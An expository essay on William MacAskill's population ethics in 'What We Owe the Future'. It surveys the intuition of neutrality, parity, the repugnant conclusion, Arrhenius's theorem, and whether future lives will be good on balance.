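# William MacAskill's population ethics and the repugnant conclusion

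## Whether it is good to create happy people

William MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher and a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that looks for how people can do the most good with their money and time. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he defends longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Much of the case depends on whether adding a person with a good life makes the world better. MacAskill, who takes up this question in chapter 8, thinks it does.

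The question belongs to population ethics, which Derek Parfit turned into a field of its own with *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in who exists and how many. Philosophers who work on such theories usually describe each life by a welfare level, a number for how good the life is for the person living it. Zero stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for that person. Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, surveys the main candidates, which include these:

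- On the **total view**, an outcome is better if the sum of everyone's welfare is greater.
- On the **average view**, an outcome is better if the average welfare is greater.
- On a **critical-level view**, one first subtracts a fixed positive amount, α, from each life's welfare and then sums the results.

If an eleventh person at level 3 is added to a world of ten people at level 8, with no effect on the others, the total rises from 80 to 83, so the world is better on the total view. The average falls from 8 to about 7.5, so the world is worse on the average view. On the critical-level view with α set at 5, the value falls from 30 to 28, because a life at level 3 counts as minus 2.

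MacAskill argues for the total view, or something very close to it. In his review of *What We Owe The Future*, Michael Plant (2023) points out that MacAskill's uncertainty between moral theories leads him to a critical-level view with a "low but positive" level, which in practice hardly differs from the total view. The total view entails the repugnant conclusion, which says that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. This is the best-known objection to the view, but MacAskill accepts the conclusion.

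Whether someone thinks it is good to create happy people largely determines how bad they should think human extinction would be. Kieran Setiya (2022) illustrates this in *The New Moral Mathematics*, a critical review of MacAskill's book for the Boston Review. If humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present size, 8 trillion more people will live. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 8 million lives in expectation, which on utilitarian arithmetic is better than saving a million people today. If future lives are left out, the same cut in risk saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the 8 billion people already alive, and saving the million is far better. The very large numbers in longtermist arguments therefore come from counting future lives as a gain, though there are other reasons to want civilisation to survive. Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding,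 Population Ethics and all that*, mentions the arts and sciences, and doubts that longtermists need a population ethics built on wellbeing.

### The intuition of neutrality

Many people feel that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. The slogan for this "intuition of neutrality" comes from Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." But he thought we have a duty not to have a child if we can predict that it would be miserable. Philosophers call the combination of these two views the procreation asymmetry.

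Greaves explains the appeal of neutrality by pointing to what follows if we reject it. If an extra good life makes the world better, we presumably have some moral reason to have children for the sake of the happiness they would enjoy, and it seems to many people that we have no such reason. The reason may be very weak, though, and other considerations can easily override it. This does not imply a duty to have children, and MacAskill writes in the book that governments should not restrict contraception or ban abortion.

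### The child with migraines

MacAskill's argument against neutrality uses a small domestic example. Pete Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, a philosopher's hostile commentary on the passage, sets it out as follows. A couple are thinking of having a child. The mother has a vitamin deficiency, and if they conceive now the child will suffer from migraines. If she takes supplements first and they conceive later, they will have a different child, without migraines. Or they can have no child. The argument then runs:

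1. If neutrality is true, having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having no child.
2. If neutrality is true, having the later, healthy child is also exactly as good as having no child.
3. Two things that are each exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other. So having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having the healthy one.
4. But it is plainly better to wait and have the healthy child.

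So neutrality is false. Greaves reports a similar, earlier argument by the philosopher John Broome. Broome compares adding the same person to the world at wellbeing level 5 and at level 100. The second addition is better than the first, so they cannot both be exactly as good as adding no one.

Broome's version is in one way harder to reject, because the same person would be better off at level 100 than at level 5. In MacAskill's example, nobody gains if the parents wait, since the child with migraines and the healthy child are different people. Someone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody could therefore deny step 4.

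Denying this has an implausible consequence, as another argument in the same chapter shows. Slight changes in when people conceive change who comes to exist, so almost any policy with long-run effects will lead to a different set of future people. If an outcome can be better only by being better for somebody, then a climate policy that leaves our distant descendants prosperous is no better than one that leaves them barely getting by. Wolfendale answers that we can owe something to "those that come after us", whoever they turn out to be, just as a school can have a duty to next year's pupils before anyone knows their names. That seems right, but accepting it means accepting that we can compare futures containing different people, which is all that step 4 requires.

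Wolfendale's objection to the migraine argument itself is that MacAskill overlooks conditional obligations. Perhaps the parents are under no pressure to have a child, but *if* they have one, they should have the one without migraines. This is hard to fault as an account of what the couple ought to do, and Katie Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, credits the philosophers Johann Frick and Jacob Nebel with a compelling version of it. MacAskill's conclusion, however, is about which outcomes are better. A ranking that fits the conditional obligation has to place the healthy child above the child with migraines, and neither child above or below childlessness. Step 3 rules out such a ranking if "neither better nor worse" means "exactly as good".

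### Setiya's reply: on a par

Setiya denies that it means this. On his reading, remaining childless and having a child whose life would go well enough are *on a par*: neither is better, but they are not exactly equal. He compares this to choosing a career. A well-paid job in philosophy is better than a badly paid one, yet both can be on a par with being a poet. If steps 1 and 2 claim parity instead of equality, step 3 does not follow.

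The idea of parity comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. To illustrate the motivation for it, Mozaffar Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, compares an excellent French meal with an excellent Italian one. Suppose neither is better. If they were exactly equal, the slightest improvement to the French meal would make it better than the Italian one, but it does not seem to. So the two meals must be related in some way that is looser than equality.

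Setiya's reply to the migraine argument succeeds. Steele writes that all parties now agree with Broome that neutrality has to be something other than exact equality. In her example, there are two people at wellbeing levels 2 and 3, and one could add a third at level 4 or level 5. One can consistently hold that neither addition is better or worse than adding no one, and that adding the person at level 5 is better than adding them at level 4. Even Richard Yetter Chappell, who attacks Setiya's review in *Puzzles for Everyone*, grants in the discussion beneath the essay that parity was never meant to be transitive. MacAskill does not appear to have published a direct reply to Setiya.

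Parity may not do everything Setiya wants it to. The meals stay on a par after a *slight* improvement. Qizilbash describes a view on which parity is rough equality, so any significant improvement breaks the tie. Only merely satisfactory lives would then be neutral, and adding a flourishing person would make the world better, which would give MacAskill most of what he wants. To keep trillions of very good lives out of the sum, Setiya needs a neutral range with no upper limit. The career analogy doesn't support such a range, because many people would no longer see a tie if the philosopher's salary were a hundred times as high.

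Some accounts of parity allow a wider range. Qizilbash suggests one on which a large enough change breaks the tie in only one direction, so that making the added life miserable would count against adding it, but making it splendid would not count in favour. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two outcomes are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either. Broome objects that opposite preferences are fine in matters of taste but implausible where the moral value of the world is at stake. He also argues that things are hard to rank when several values compete, whereas two glasses of lemonade that differ only in how much pleasure they give are easy to rank, and adding a person seems to him more like the lemonade case. Qizilbash replies that comparing a world where someone exists with one where they do not involves an extra dimension, which could make the comparison rough even if only one value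 is in play. He may be right, but it is unclear why the comparison would stay rough however good the life becomes.

### How neutral lives cancel gains and losses

Broome's most damaging objection grants that neutrality is not equality and asks what happens next. He calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". Steele works through an example from Rabinowicz, with four worlds and up to three people:

| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
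|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

Suppose that lives at levels 1 and 3 are both neutral. Then E is neither better nor worse than D, and F is neither better nor worse than G. F is better than E, since its total welfare is higher (9 against 8) and equally shared. D therefore cannot be better than F, because it would then also be better than E. Yet the second person loses a unit of welfare in the move from D to F, and the only other change is the addition of someone whose existence was supposed to make no difference, so the loss goes uncounted.

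Adding a person can cancel out a gain in the same way. Going from G to E raises the second person from 3 to 4 and adds a third person at level 1. F is better than E, so if E were better than G, F would be better than G too. But F is not better than G, so E is not either.

Broome draws a drastic conclusion from this about climate change. Warming will probably change the size of the future population a great deal. If that change is neutral, it may cancel out the harm warming does, and we would have to conclude "that global warming is probably not bad, but neutral". Steele thinks that Broome assumes an unusually strict version of neutrality, on which we cannot compare two populations of the same size if they are made up of different people. Neutrality cancels out less harm if we compare such populations by their total welfare.

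It is still greedy enough to cause a problem for Setiya, who assumes that most of us rank world peace above the death of 99 percent of humanity, and that above extinction. Steele answers that if neutrality has no upper limit, peace and extinction themselves are plausibly incommensurable. A third possible future shows why. In it, the people alive today fare as badly as they would in an extinction, but humanity carries on and later generations are so happy that total welfare is higher than under peace, with the same number of people. This future is better than peace, but it is not better than extinction, because it differs from extinction only by the addition of good lives. So peace cannot be better than extinction either. Setiya could avoid this conclusion by capping the neutral range, so that adding sufficiently good lives does make the world better, or by denying that large gains to some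 people can outweigh the ruin of others. The second option is open to him, but it is a further commitment that does not follow from neutrality.

Chappell makes a similar point without the arithmetic. If neutrality is true, the prospect of a future utopia is no better than that of a barren rock, and a good enough party for people alive now could make up for the end of humanity. By the same reasoning, a good enough party in Cleopatra's time could have made up for humanity ending then. A commenter under the essay replied that people alive today may want humanity to continue, and that on some versions of neutrality this is a reason to create successors. This softens the example, but the value of the whole future would still depend on what the present generation wants. Chappell adds that neutrality doesn't even make utopia better than a vast population of lives barely worth living, which might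 have justified accepting its other implications. It makes the two merely on a par.

### Letting the available options decide

A defender of neutrality can block the migraine argument without appealing to parity. One reader of the book suggested in an online discussion that having no child is exactly as good as the *best* available way of having a child whose life would not be bad. If the couple can have only the child with migraines, having that child and having none are equally good. If they can also have a healthy child, having the healthy child is as good as having none, and having the child with migraines is worse than either. On this view, steps 1 and 2 of the argument are never true together.

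The drawback is that the ranking of two outcomes depends on whether a third is available. If the pharmacy runs out of supplements, having the child with migraines goes from being worse than having no child to being just as good, although nothing about that child's life has changed. Greaves calls this "choice-set-dependence" and regards it as arguably a deep problem, but notes that Christopher Meacham and others count it as a virtue. She also reports Jacob Ross's objection that such rules can give us reason to avoid creating a person with a superb life merely because a still better life was possible.

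Under the best-developed theories in this family, we should minimise harm, where a person's harm is the gap between the life they have and the best life they could have had. The simple version fails in MacAskill's case because each of the two children exists in only one of the options. Neither could have had a better life, so neither is harmed, and on this theory the parents have no reason to wait. Meacham fixes this by treating the later child as the counterpart of the earlier one.

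### What people think when asked

Both sides appeal to intuition. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied people's intuitions about such questions in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the two studies on adding people, participants thought it was good to create a new happy person and bad to create a new unhappy one, rather than neutral in either case.

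The finding is only weak evidence against treating neutrality as common sense. Stijn Bruers, who assessed it in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has little confidence in it. He expects people's answers to depend on the options they are given, and thinks neutrality-like views might be stronger where they help to avoid the repugnant conclusion. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, doubted that participants had judged the new life by itself, since people find it very hard to ignore what a child means for its parents and for society. The finding also comes from research in which participants were willing to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare, and few philosophers would base a theory on that judgement.

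### What neutrality would change

Plant calls neutrality a "severe challenge" to longtermism, because anyone who accepts it would be indifferent to whether happy future generations exist. He thinks MacAskill dismisses it too quickly, given that philosophers such as Frick and Melinda Roberts believe on reflection that it is roughly correct. The claim that "future people count" sounds uncontroversial when applied to people who will exist whatever we do, but Plant finds it far less obvious for hypothetical people, who make up almost everyone in the far future.

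MacAskill writes in the book that a reader who accepts neutrality might think it much more important to make the future good while civilisation lasts than to make civilisation last longer. Such a reader would still want to prevent the deaths of people now alive, and might mourn the art and science that would never exist, but would not see the absence of future generations as a loss in itself. Work on dangers that threaten only extinction, such as some engineered pandemics, would lose much of its special urgency. Work on climate change or political institutions would keep that urgency, as would efforts to stop an authoritarian state from using powerful AI to entrench itself. Greaves and MacAskill had already argued in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that their case holds under several plausible changes in population ethics.

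Steele agrees that denying the value of extra lives does not refute longtermism. Even with a fixed population size, one can think that large enough benefits to people far in the future justify significant losses now, much as Peter Singer argues that we should give up comforts to help the distant poor. Greedy neutrality even helps the case for longtermism, since adding enough neutral lives can cancel out losses to present people. Steele is more disturbed that it can also cancel out gains to present people.

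The same problem affects the causes that neutrality was supposed to still support. A policy that improves the future will almost always also change how many people live in it. Suppose better institutions lead to a future with more people, all of them happier than the people who would otherwise have lived. If the neutral range has no upper limit, even that future may not count as an improvement, by the same reasoning that implied peace was only as good as extinction.

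## Why MacAskill accepts the repugnant conclusion

Anyone who agrees that extra happy lives make the world better has to face the repugnant conclusion. The total view implies it, because enough tiny amounts of welfare add up to more than any large amount. Parfit's mere addition paradox leads to the same conclusion without relying on totals, so rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid it. MacAskill's case for accepting the conclusion starts from this paradox.

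### The mere addition paradox

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, works through the paradox with numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *What We Owe the Future*. He compares three worlds:

| World | Who lives there | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion people at 100 | 100 | 500 billion |
| B | 5 billion at 100 and 5 billion at 80 | 90 | 900 billion |
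| C | 10 billion at 95 | 95 | 950 billion |

B seems better than A, since it only adds people with very good lives, perhaps on another planet, at no cost to anyone. C seems better than B, since people are happier on average and all equally well off. So C is better than A, although everyone in C is worse off than everyone in A. The same two moves then lead to 20 billion people at 90, 40 billion at 85 and eventually a vast population at 0.01. It takes more than 50 trillion people at that level to beat world A's total. (Alexander's own figure, a trillion, is too low.)

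Repeating the steps only makes the decline in wellbeing feel gradual. One round is enough if it adds enough people. For example, one could add 60 trillion people with a wellbeing of 0.001 to world A, then bring everyone to 0.01, which slightly raises the average.

The argument needs three premises:

- **Dominance addition:** if everyone who already exists gains, and the only other change is the addition of people with good lives, the world is better. (Strictly, then, the first 5 billion should gain something in the move to B. A tiny gain would do.)
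- **Non-anti-egalitarianism:** a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.
- **Transitivity:** if C is better than B, and B is better than A, then C is better than A.

One reader of the review complained that the levelling step covertly assumes communism. Alexander rejects the repugnant conclusion but defends this step in a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten. He says nobody is taking anything from anyone, because the question is which world to create. If we had thought of C first, switching to B would mean choosing half the population at random, raising them from 95 to 100 and dropping the rest to 80, and few people would want that.

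Dominance addition is more open to dispute. On "greedy" versions of neutrality, a change can benefit everyone alive, add only good lives and still not be an improvement. MacAskill knows of such views, but in the book's online *End Notes* he sets aside parity and incomparability "to keep this discussion manageable", and assumes that for any two worlds, either one is better or they are equally good. His argument therefore does not address Setiya's position.

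MacAskill calls the premises "close to indisputable". The philosopher B.V.E. Hyde objects that their plausibility is no reason to accept the conclusion, because it is what makes the argument a paradox. This criticism would be fair if that were MacAskill's only argument, but he also argues that the theories that avoid the conclusion have implications at least as bad.

### What the alternatives cost

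The average view ranks world A above a vast population at welfare 0.01, but it goes wrong when people are suffering. If 5 billion people are in hell, each at −100, adding 5 billion more at −90 raises the average to −95, so the view counts this as an improvement. One commenter agreed that it was. Alexander joked that such a person belonged in a museum, though participants in the experiments by Caviola, Althaus and colleagues said much the same.

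Some economists average wellbeing within each generation and then add up the generations. MacAskill replies with a case in which the next generation could be either ten million people with wellbeing of −100, or those ten million plus ten billion more at −99.9. This version of the view recommends the second option because its average is higher.

The average view also leads to repugnant results in some settings. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), study choices that leave a large background population unaffected. If a thousand people are at level zero, adding ten people at 100 raises the average to 0.990, but adding a million people at 1 raises it to 0.999, so adding the million is better on the average view. If the background lives are miserable, the view can even imply that adding many bad lives is better than adding a few good ones. Mark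 Budolfson argues that the repugnant conclusion is a special problem for the total view only if the choice affects everyone, as in Parfit's original example. Real choices never affect everyone, if only because they don't change the lives of people who have already died.

A critical-level view blocks the paradox at its first step. If the critical level is 1, adding people at 0.5 makes the world worse, even though their lives are good for them. But a hundred lives at 0.5 count as −50, while one life at −10 counts as −11, so on this view, it is better to add one person who suffers than a hundred people whose lives are mildly good. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion.

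### Arrhenius's theorem

In 2000 the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that some such cost is unavoidable. His theorem concerns theories that rank populations by people's welfare, and it assumes some very modest principles, such as that one population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off. As a commenter quoted on Astral Codex Ten summarises the result, any such theory must accept at least one of these:

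- the repugnant conclusion
- the sadistic conclusion
- the anti-egalitarian conclusion, that an unequal population can be better than a perfectly equal one of the same size with higher average welfare
- an extreme priority for the worst off, on which, roughly, no gain to anyone else can make up for a slight worsening of the worst life.

Rejecting the levelling step in the paradox means accepting the anti-egalitarian conclusion. The critical-level view, which treats mildly good lives as making the world worse, leads to the sadistic conclusion. Ranking worlds by the welfare of their worst-off member avoids both of these and the repugnant conclusion, but it lets a single bad life outweigh any number of splendid ones.

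Arrhenius, Budolfson and Dean Spears write in *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?* that results like this theorem appear to show that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. The theorem does not determine which one. Michael Huemer argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) that the false one is the belief that the repugnant conclusion is unacceptable, because opposition to it rests on a bare intuition that several factors may distort. MacAskill cites Huemer's paper in his notes.

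### What exactly MacAskill accepts

MacAskill accepts the conclusion more tentatively than his critics sometimes suggest. He writes that he "inclines towards" this view, and that nobody should be extremely confident in any view in population ethics. He also thinks that a life at 0.01 might not be so bad. Parfit pictured such a life as one of Muzak and potatoes. Many of us may imagine something worse because we confuse a life barely worth living with a life that someone is close to ending. Alexander replies that he is repelled instead by making people sadder and poorer than they could have been to fit more of them in.

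MacAskill also signed *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues 2021), a public statement by 29 academics, including Broome and Steele. It states that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. This is much weaker than claiming that the conclusion is true, which the signatories disagreed about. Plant worries that readers of MacAskill's book will take the statement to mean that philosophers have reluctantly accepted the total view, when many still reject it outright. His worry is reasonable, especially about a general audience. The statement does support MacAskill's narrower claim that one counterintuitive implication cannot settle the matter, but Arrhenius's theorem supports that claim better.

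### A critical level chosen under uncertainty

The reasoning behind MacAskill's "low but positive" critical level comes from *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, by Greaves and Toby Ord. They treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, and so multiply the value each theory assigns to an option by the probability that the theory is true, then add up the results.

Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in the average view and 1 percent confident in the total view, and can add a person at level 50 to a population at level 100. In a population of ten, the addition lowers the average by about 4.5 points, and the average view outweighs the total view. In a population of ten billion, the average barely moves, while total welfare still rises by 50. If a point of average welfare matters as much as a point of total welfare, the total view outweighs the average view once there are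 about a hundred people. A different exchange rate would change that number, but the total view would still outweigh the average view in a large enough population.

Critical-level views keep their influence in large populations too, because they also count each additional life in full. Greaves and Ord show that a person's credences in several such views combine into a credence in a single view. Being 40 percent confident in the total view and 10 percent confident in a view with critical level α has the same effect as being 50 percent confident in a view with critical level α/5. So someone who finds the total view the most plausible of these views, but gives the others some weight, ends up with a low but positive critical level.

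Greaves and Ord imagine that people today could give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime welfare to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion people per century, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only present people opposes it. Someone who weighs the two views by how likely they are should therefore make the sacrifice even if they think the total view is only a fiftieth as likely as its rival.

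The repugnant conclusion still follows in a slightly altered form. If the critical level is 1, World A is worth 495 billion, because each of its 5 billion people counts for 99. A life at 1.01 counts for 0.01, so 50 trillion such lives are worth 500 billion, which is more than World A. Greaves and Ord call this the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion and concede that it is unlikely to satisfy anyone who disliked the original. A higher critical level would make the lives in the larger world better, but more good lives would then count as bad additions.

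This version follows even if someone thinks the total and critical-level views are almost certainly false. Greaves and Ord compare it to Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. They grant that this may be a reason to reject their method for extremely small probabilities, but they do not think it undermines the extinction case, because they think an honest enquirer should give the total and critical-level views a probability of at least about 1 percent.

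Their calculation also leaves out theories on which some worlds are incomparable, which they admit is a fairly large restriction. MacAskill's low critical level is therefore a compromise only among theories that rank every pair of worlds. It gives no weight to Setiya's version of neutrality, and MacAskill would need another argument to show that including it makes little difference.

### Alexander's refusal

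Alexander agrees that each step of the paradox looks right but rejects the conclusion. In his review he compares arguing with moral philosophers to a mugging, and says he would simply stay in world A with its 5 billion blissful inhabitants. He later explained that his intuition that the steps are valid conflicts with his intuition that the result is bad. He feels the second more strongly, so he says "I will reject whatever I need to reject", though he is not sure what that is.

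This is a legitimate way to argue. If an argument is valid, one cannot accept its premises and deny its conclusion, but one can reject a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. But resolving to stay in world A settles only one choice. It gives no guidance on whether B or C is better, and a person who cannot say which premise is false cannot know which other judgements depend on it.

The rule he does propose is that creating people whose lives are below zero is always bad, and creating people whose lives are positive but below average is neutral to slightly bad. He accepts that this makes it a very minor sin for very poor people to have children, but thinks the parents' joy more than makes up for it. A commenter raised two objections. First, if everyone followed the rule, humanity would die out, since every real population has someone below average who should not have been born. Second,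 the rule implies the sadistic conclusion. If creating a below-average life counts as even −0.1, then creating two hundred of them is worse than creating one person at −10.

The first objection is weak, because Alexander allows other benefits to outweigh the sin. The second is sound, and he retreated to a simpler rule: morality forbids creating people with lives below zero and "says nothing at all" about creating people with lives above it. Under this rule, we can decide whether to create people with lives above zero based on how we feel that day and whether the choice is likely to lead to something terrible.

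This is the procreation asymmetry again. By itself, it does not imply that the couple should wait and have the child without migraines, though Alexander could add a conditional obligation like Wolfendale's.

The rule may also fail to stop the slide from A to C. If adding the second 5 billion people is morally neutral, we may add them, and once they exist the case for levelling is strong. *Repugnance and replacement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even some person-affecting views, which care about how outcomes affect particular people, endorse the repugnant conclusion in a choice among three such worlds. Alexander's answer is to look at where the sequence leads and decline the first step. That works, but it makes creating 5 billion happy people objectionable because of what someone might do next.

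He also gives up the idea that a large happy future is better because of the people in it. He still wants humanity to flourish, partly for its achievements. He says he would prefer a magnificent galactic civilisation of five thousand people to an ordinary Arkansas town of 80,000 kept going indefinitely behind a force field.

### Hoel and Quiggin

Two other critics think the mistake comes earlier, in the idea that one can add up welfare across people at all. MacAskill does not appear to have published a direct reply to them or to Alexander, though he designed his 2026 theory to avoid the standard repugnant conclusion by giving less value to near-copies of the same experience.

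Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, argues in *We owe the future, but why?* (2022) that utilitarians treat good and evil as mounds of dirt that can always be piled higher or traded against each other. He thinks some differences are qualitative, so that no number of stubbed toes adds up to a holocaust. Many people would agree about the toes, but the paradox begins with some people giving up a little so that others can gain more, not with trading trivial things for terrible ones. Hoel would have to say where that becomes wrong. Suppose the qualitative line between excellent and merely decent lives falls at a welfare level of 50. He would then have to reject a change from a world with half its people at 51 and half at 40 to one with everybody at 49, although the losers lose 2 points and the gainers gain 9.

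Hoel also doubts that anyone could show that every moral system has repugnant implications. Arrhenius's theorem shows something close to this for theories that rank populations by welfare. A morality of rights and duties can avoid the theorem if it does not rank populations, but it then needs another way to choose between policies that lead to different futures.

In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, the economist John Quiggin (2023) defends average utility as a guide for governments rather than individuals. He argues that when a family or a state considers having more children, it should compare how people fare if the children are born with how people fare if they are not, and that it makes no sense to give weight in the second case to children who don't exist. But the total view gives them no weight there either, because it counts only the people who exist in each outcome. The totals differ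 because one outcome contains more people.

Quiggin then recasts the conclusion as a choice between letting families decide, which leads to a smaller, better-off population, and pushing up birth rates, which leads to a larger, worse-off one. Most people would choose the first, but his example assumes that growth makes existing people worse off, whereas nobody loses anything in the first step of the paradox. He dismisses Parfit's cases as ones no actual polity could face. That may be true of a world with a single blissful inhabitant, but a version of the hell case is easier to imagine. If famine had pushed most lives in a country below zero, a government that maximised average welfare would have reason to encourage births, as long as the children would suffer slightly less than the average citizen.

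## Whether the future will be good on balance

The total view favours a larger future only if the lives in it are good on balance. If the average life were slightly worse than no life at all, doubling the number of people would double the loss, and preventing human extinction would do harm. In chapter 9 of his book, MacAskill therefore asks whether lives today are worth living and whether future lives will be.

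### Are people's lives worth living now?

Survey researchers often ask people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. About 5 percent of the world's population choose 0 or 1, and another 5 percent choose 2. The ladder has no mark for a life that is neither good nor bad, so MacAskill takes this neutral point from a separate British study. According to Astral Codex Ten, combining the two suggests that 5 to 10 percent of people have lives below neutral.

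The British study is weak evidence. Only 70 people took part, and interviews with ten people in its second part suggested that some participants misunderstood the question. About half gave answers implying that no step on the ladder is below neutral, while a sizeable minority treated a life at step 0 as infinitely bad. MacAskill lists these problems in the notes to *What We Owe The Future* and says firm conclusions need more research. It would help to ask the same people both questions. People tend to judge their lives by those around them, so step 2 in London may describe a very different life from step 2 in Nairobi.

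Another approach is to ask about single moments. Matt Killingsworth and colleagues contacted 8,500 people at random times of day and asked what they were doing and whether they would skip to the end of it if skipping had no negative consequences. Someone making tea, for example, would still get the tea but miss the experience of making it. On average, people chose to skip 40 percent of their waking hours, according to critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022). A few joyful hours can make up for many dull ones, so someone who would skip much of their time can still have a good life. When the researchers compared what people would skip with what they would keep, about 12 percent seemed to have lives that they would rather skip altogether.

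People might also skip a drive to a theme park because they are impatient to arrive, even if they are enjoying the drive. MacAskill answers that people in a smaller study chose to skip about as much when they looked back on past time, with nothing left to be impatient for. Happier people also skip less. If skipping only reflected a preference for the next, better experience, happy and unhappy people would skip equally often. So impatience is not the whole explanation, but it could still inflate the figure. The study also measures only how life feels. A novelist might gladly skip the tedium of writing and still think writing the book made their life better.

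The simplest approach is to ask people directly. In an American survey, 40 percent said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 44 percent said the two were about even, and 16 percent said there was more suffering. Nine percent wished they had never been born. A survey in India gave similar results. If suffering counts even slightly more than the same amount of happiness, the 44 percent also have lives that are bad on balance, bringing the total to 60 percent. But at least 7 percent reported more suffering than happiness without wishing they had never been born, so some people evidently value things in their lives besides happiness and the absence of suffering.

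At face value, between 5 and 16 percent of people have lives below zero. Alexander settles on 10 percent, which he uses to picture a life barely worth living. Total welfare also depends on how far below zero the worst lives are, which none of these figures measures.

### Animals

Factory farms now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, and American slaughterhouses scalded 440,000 chickens alive in 2019, according to official records. MacAskill thinks most farmed animals have lives that are worse than no life. He mentions Bailey Norwood as one of the few experts who disagree. Norwood thinks most chickens raised for meat have positive wellbeing, though his own co-author takes a different view. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, he and Moorhouse write that the suffering caused by animal farming may outweigh most or all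 of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries, and that the world may be no better overall than it was before those gains.

Wild animals are harder to assess. One way to compare a fish with a human is to weight each by its number of neurons, but if invertebrates count, this method implies that we should care almost exclusively about nematodes, which are tiny worms. It is also unclear whether wild animals' lives are good for them.

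Even a low critical level like MacAskill's greatly changes how wild animals count. Suppose the level is 1 and a fish's whole life is worth 0.1 to the fish. A trillion such fish count as a gain of 100 billion on the total view, but as a loss of 900 billion on the critical-level view. In a note to the book, MacAskill accepts that on a view like his, most wild animals make the world worse by existing, even if their lives are good for them. Plant's remark that the two views hardly differ in practice is therefore false of wild animals, though it may be true of humans.

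### Why MacAskill is hopeful

If animals count, the present gives little support for optimism. MacAskill bases his case for the future instead on people's motives. People often produce good things because they want them, for themselves or for others, but they rarely produce bad things for that reason. Suffering is usually a side effect, as when someone has a painful operation to get well. Sadists are rare exceptions. MacAskill therefore expects a richer civilisation to put more of its resources into good things, and he thinks eutopia, a future close to the best we could achieve, is much more likely than "anti-eutopia", the worst possible future.

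MacAskill grants that the worst future would be worse than the best would be good. One reason to think so is that evolution may have made severe pain more intense than any pleasure, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in an instant but cannot gain nearly as much so quickly.

Whether the future is good in expectation depends on which of these two differences is larger. Suppose, for illustration, that eutopia has a 10 percent chance and is worth 100, anti-eutopia has a 0.1 percent chance, and everything in between is worth zero.

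| Value of anti-eutopia | Contribution of eutopia | Contribution of anti-eutopia | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | +10 | −1 | +9 |
| −10,000 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| −100,000 | +10 | −100 | −90 |

Eutopia is a hundred times more likely than anti-eutopia here, so the expected value is positive as long as anti-eutopia is less than a hundred times as bad as eutopia is good. MacAskill judges that the difference in likelihood matters more and concludes that we have "grounds for hope".

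One reader objected that this comparison ignores the futures in between, which are much more likely than either extreme. Where nobody directs resources towards anything, evolution produces animals that probably suffer more than they enjoy, and a civilisation that spreads through space may take such life with it. In the first row of the table, the futures in between have a combined probability of 89.9 percent. If they are worth −10 on average, a tenth as bad as eutopia is good, they cancel out almost all of the +9.

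Factory farming strengthens this objection. Chickens suffer because people want cheap meat, though hardly anyone wants them to suffer. Suffering is usually a side effect, which explains why the very worst futures are unlikely but gives no reason to expect the side effects to be small. Another reader replied that recent history shows things getting better. Human life has improved in many ways, but it is much less clear that things are getting better once animals count. MacAskill presents the comparison of the two extremes only as a way to make some progress on the question.

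### Can happiness outweigh extreme suffering?

All these calculations assume that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Magnus Vinding (2022) objects that the book never defends this assumption. He asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme and incessant suffering of trillions of beings, who might be only a small minority in a very large civilisation.

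Vinding gives reasons to doubt that the future will be good on balance. One is that suffering is a problem for whoever suffers, whereas missing pleasure is not a problem if nobody exists to miss it. Some theories of wellbeing go further and treat happiness as freedom from craving and discomfort, so a life can get no better than untroubled contentment. On these theories, creating a happy person adds nothing good to the world except through that person's effects on others.

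Vinding also thinks MacAskill focuses on the wrong problem. The repugnant conclusion need not involve any suffering. The *very* repugnant conclusion, which the total view also implies, says that enough lives barely worth living can compensate for any number of hellish ones. According to Vinding, MacAskill has called this the strongest objection to his favoured view.

Vinding points out that the studies in chapter 9 concern trade-offs within a single life, mostly between everyday experiences, so they do not support MacAskill's argument here. In a small survey of 99 people, about 45 percent said they would not accept even one minute of extreme suffering for any amount of happiness.

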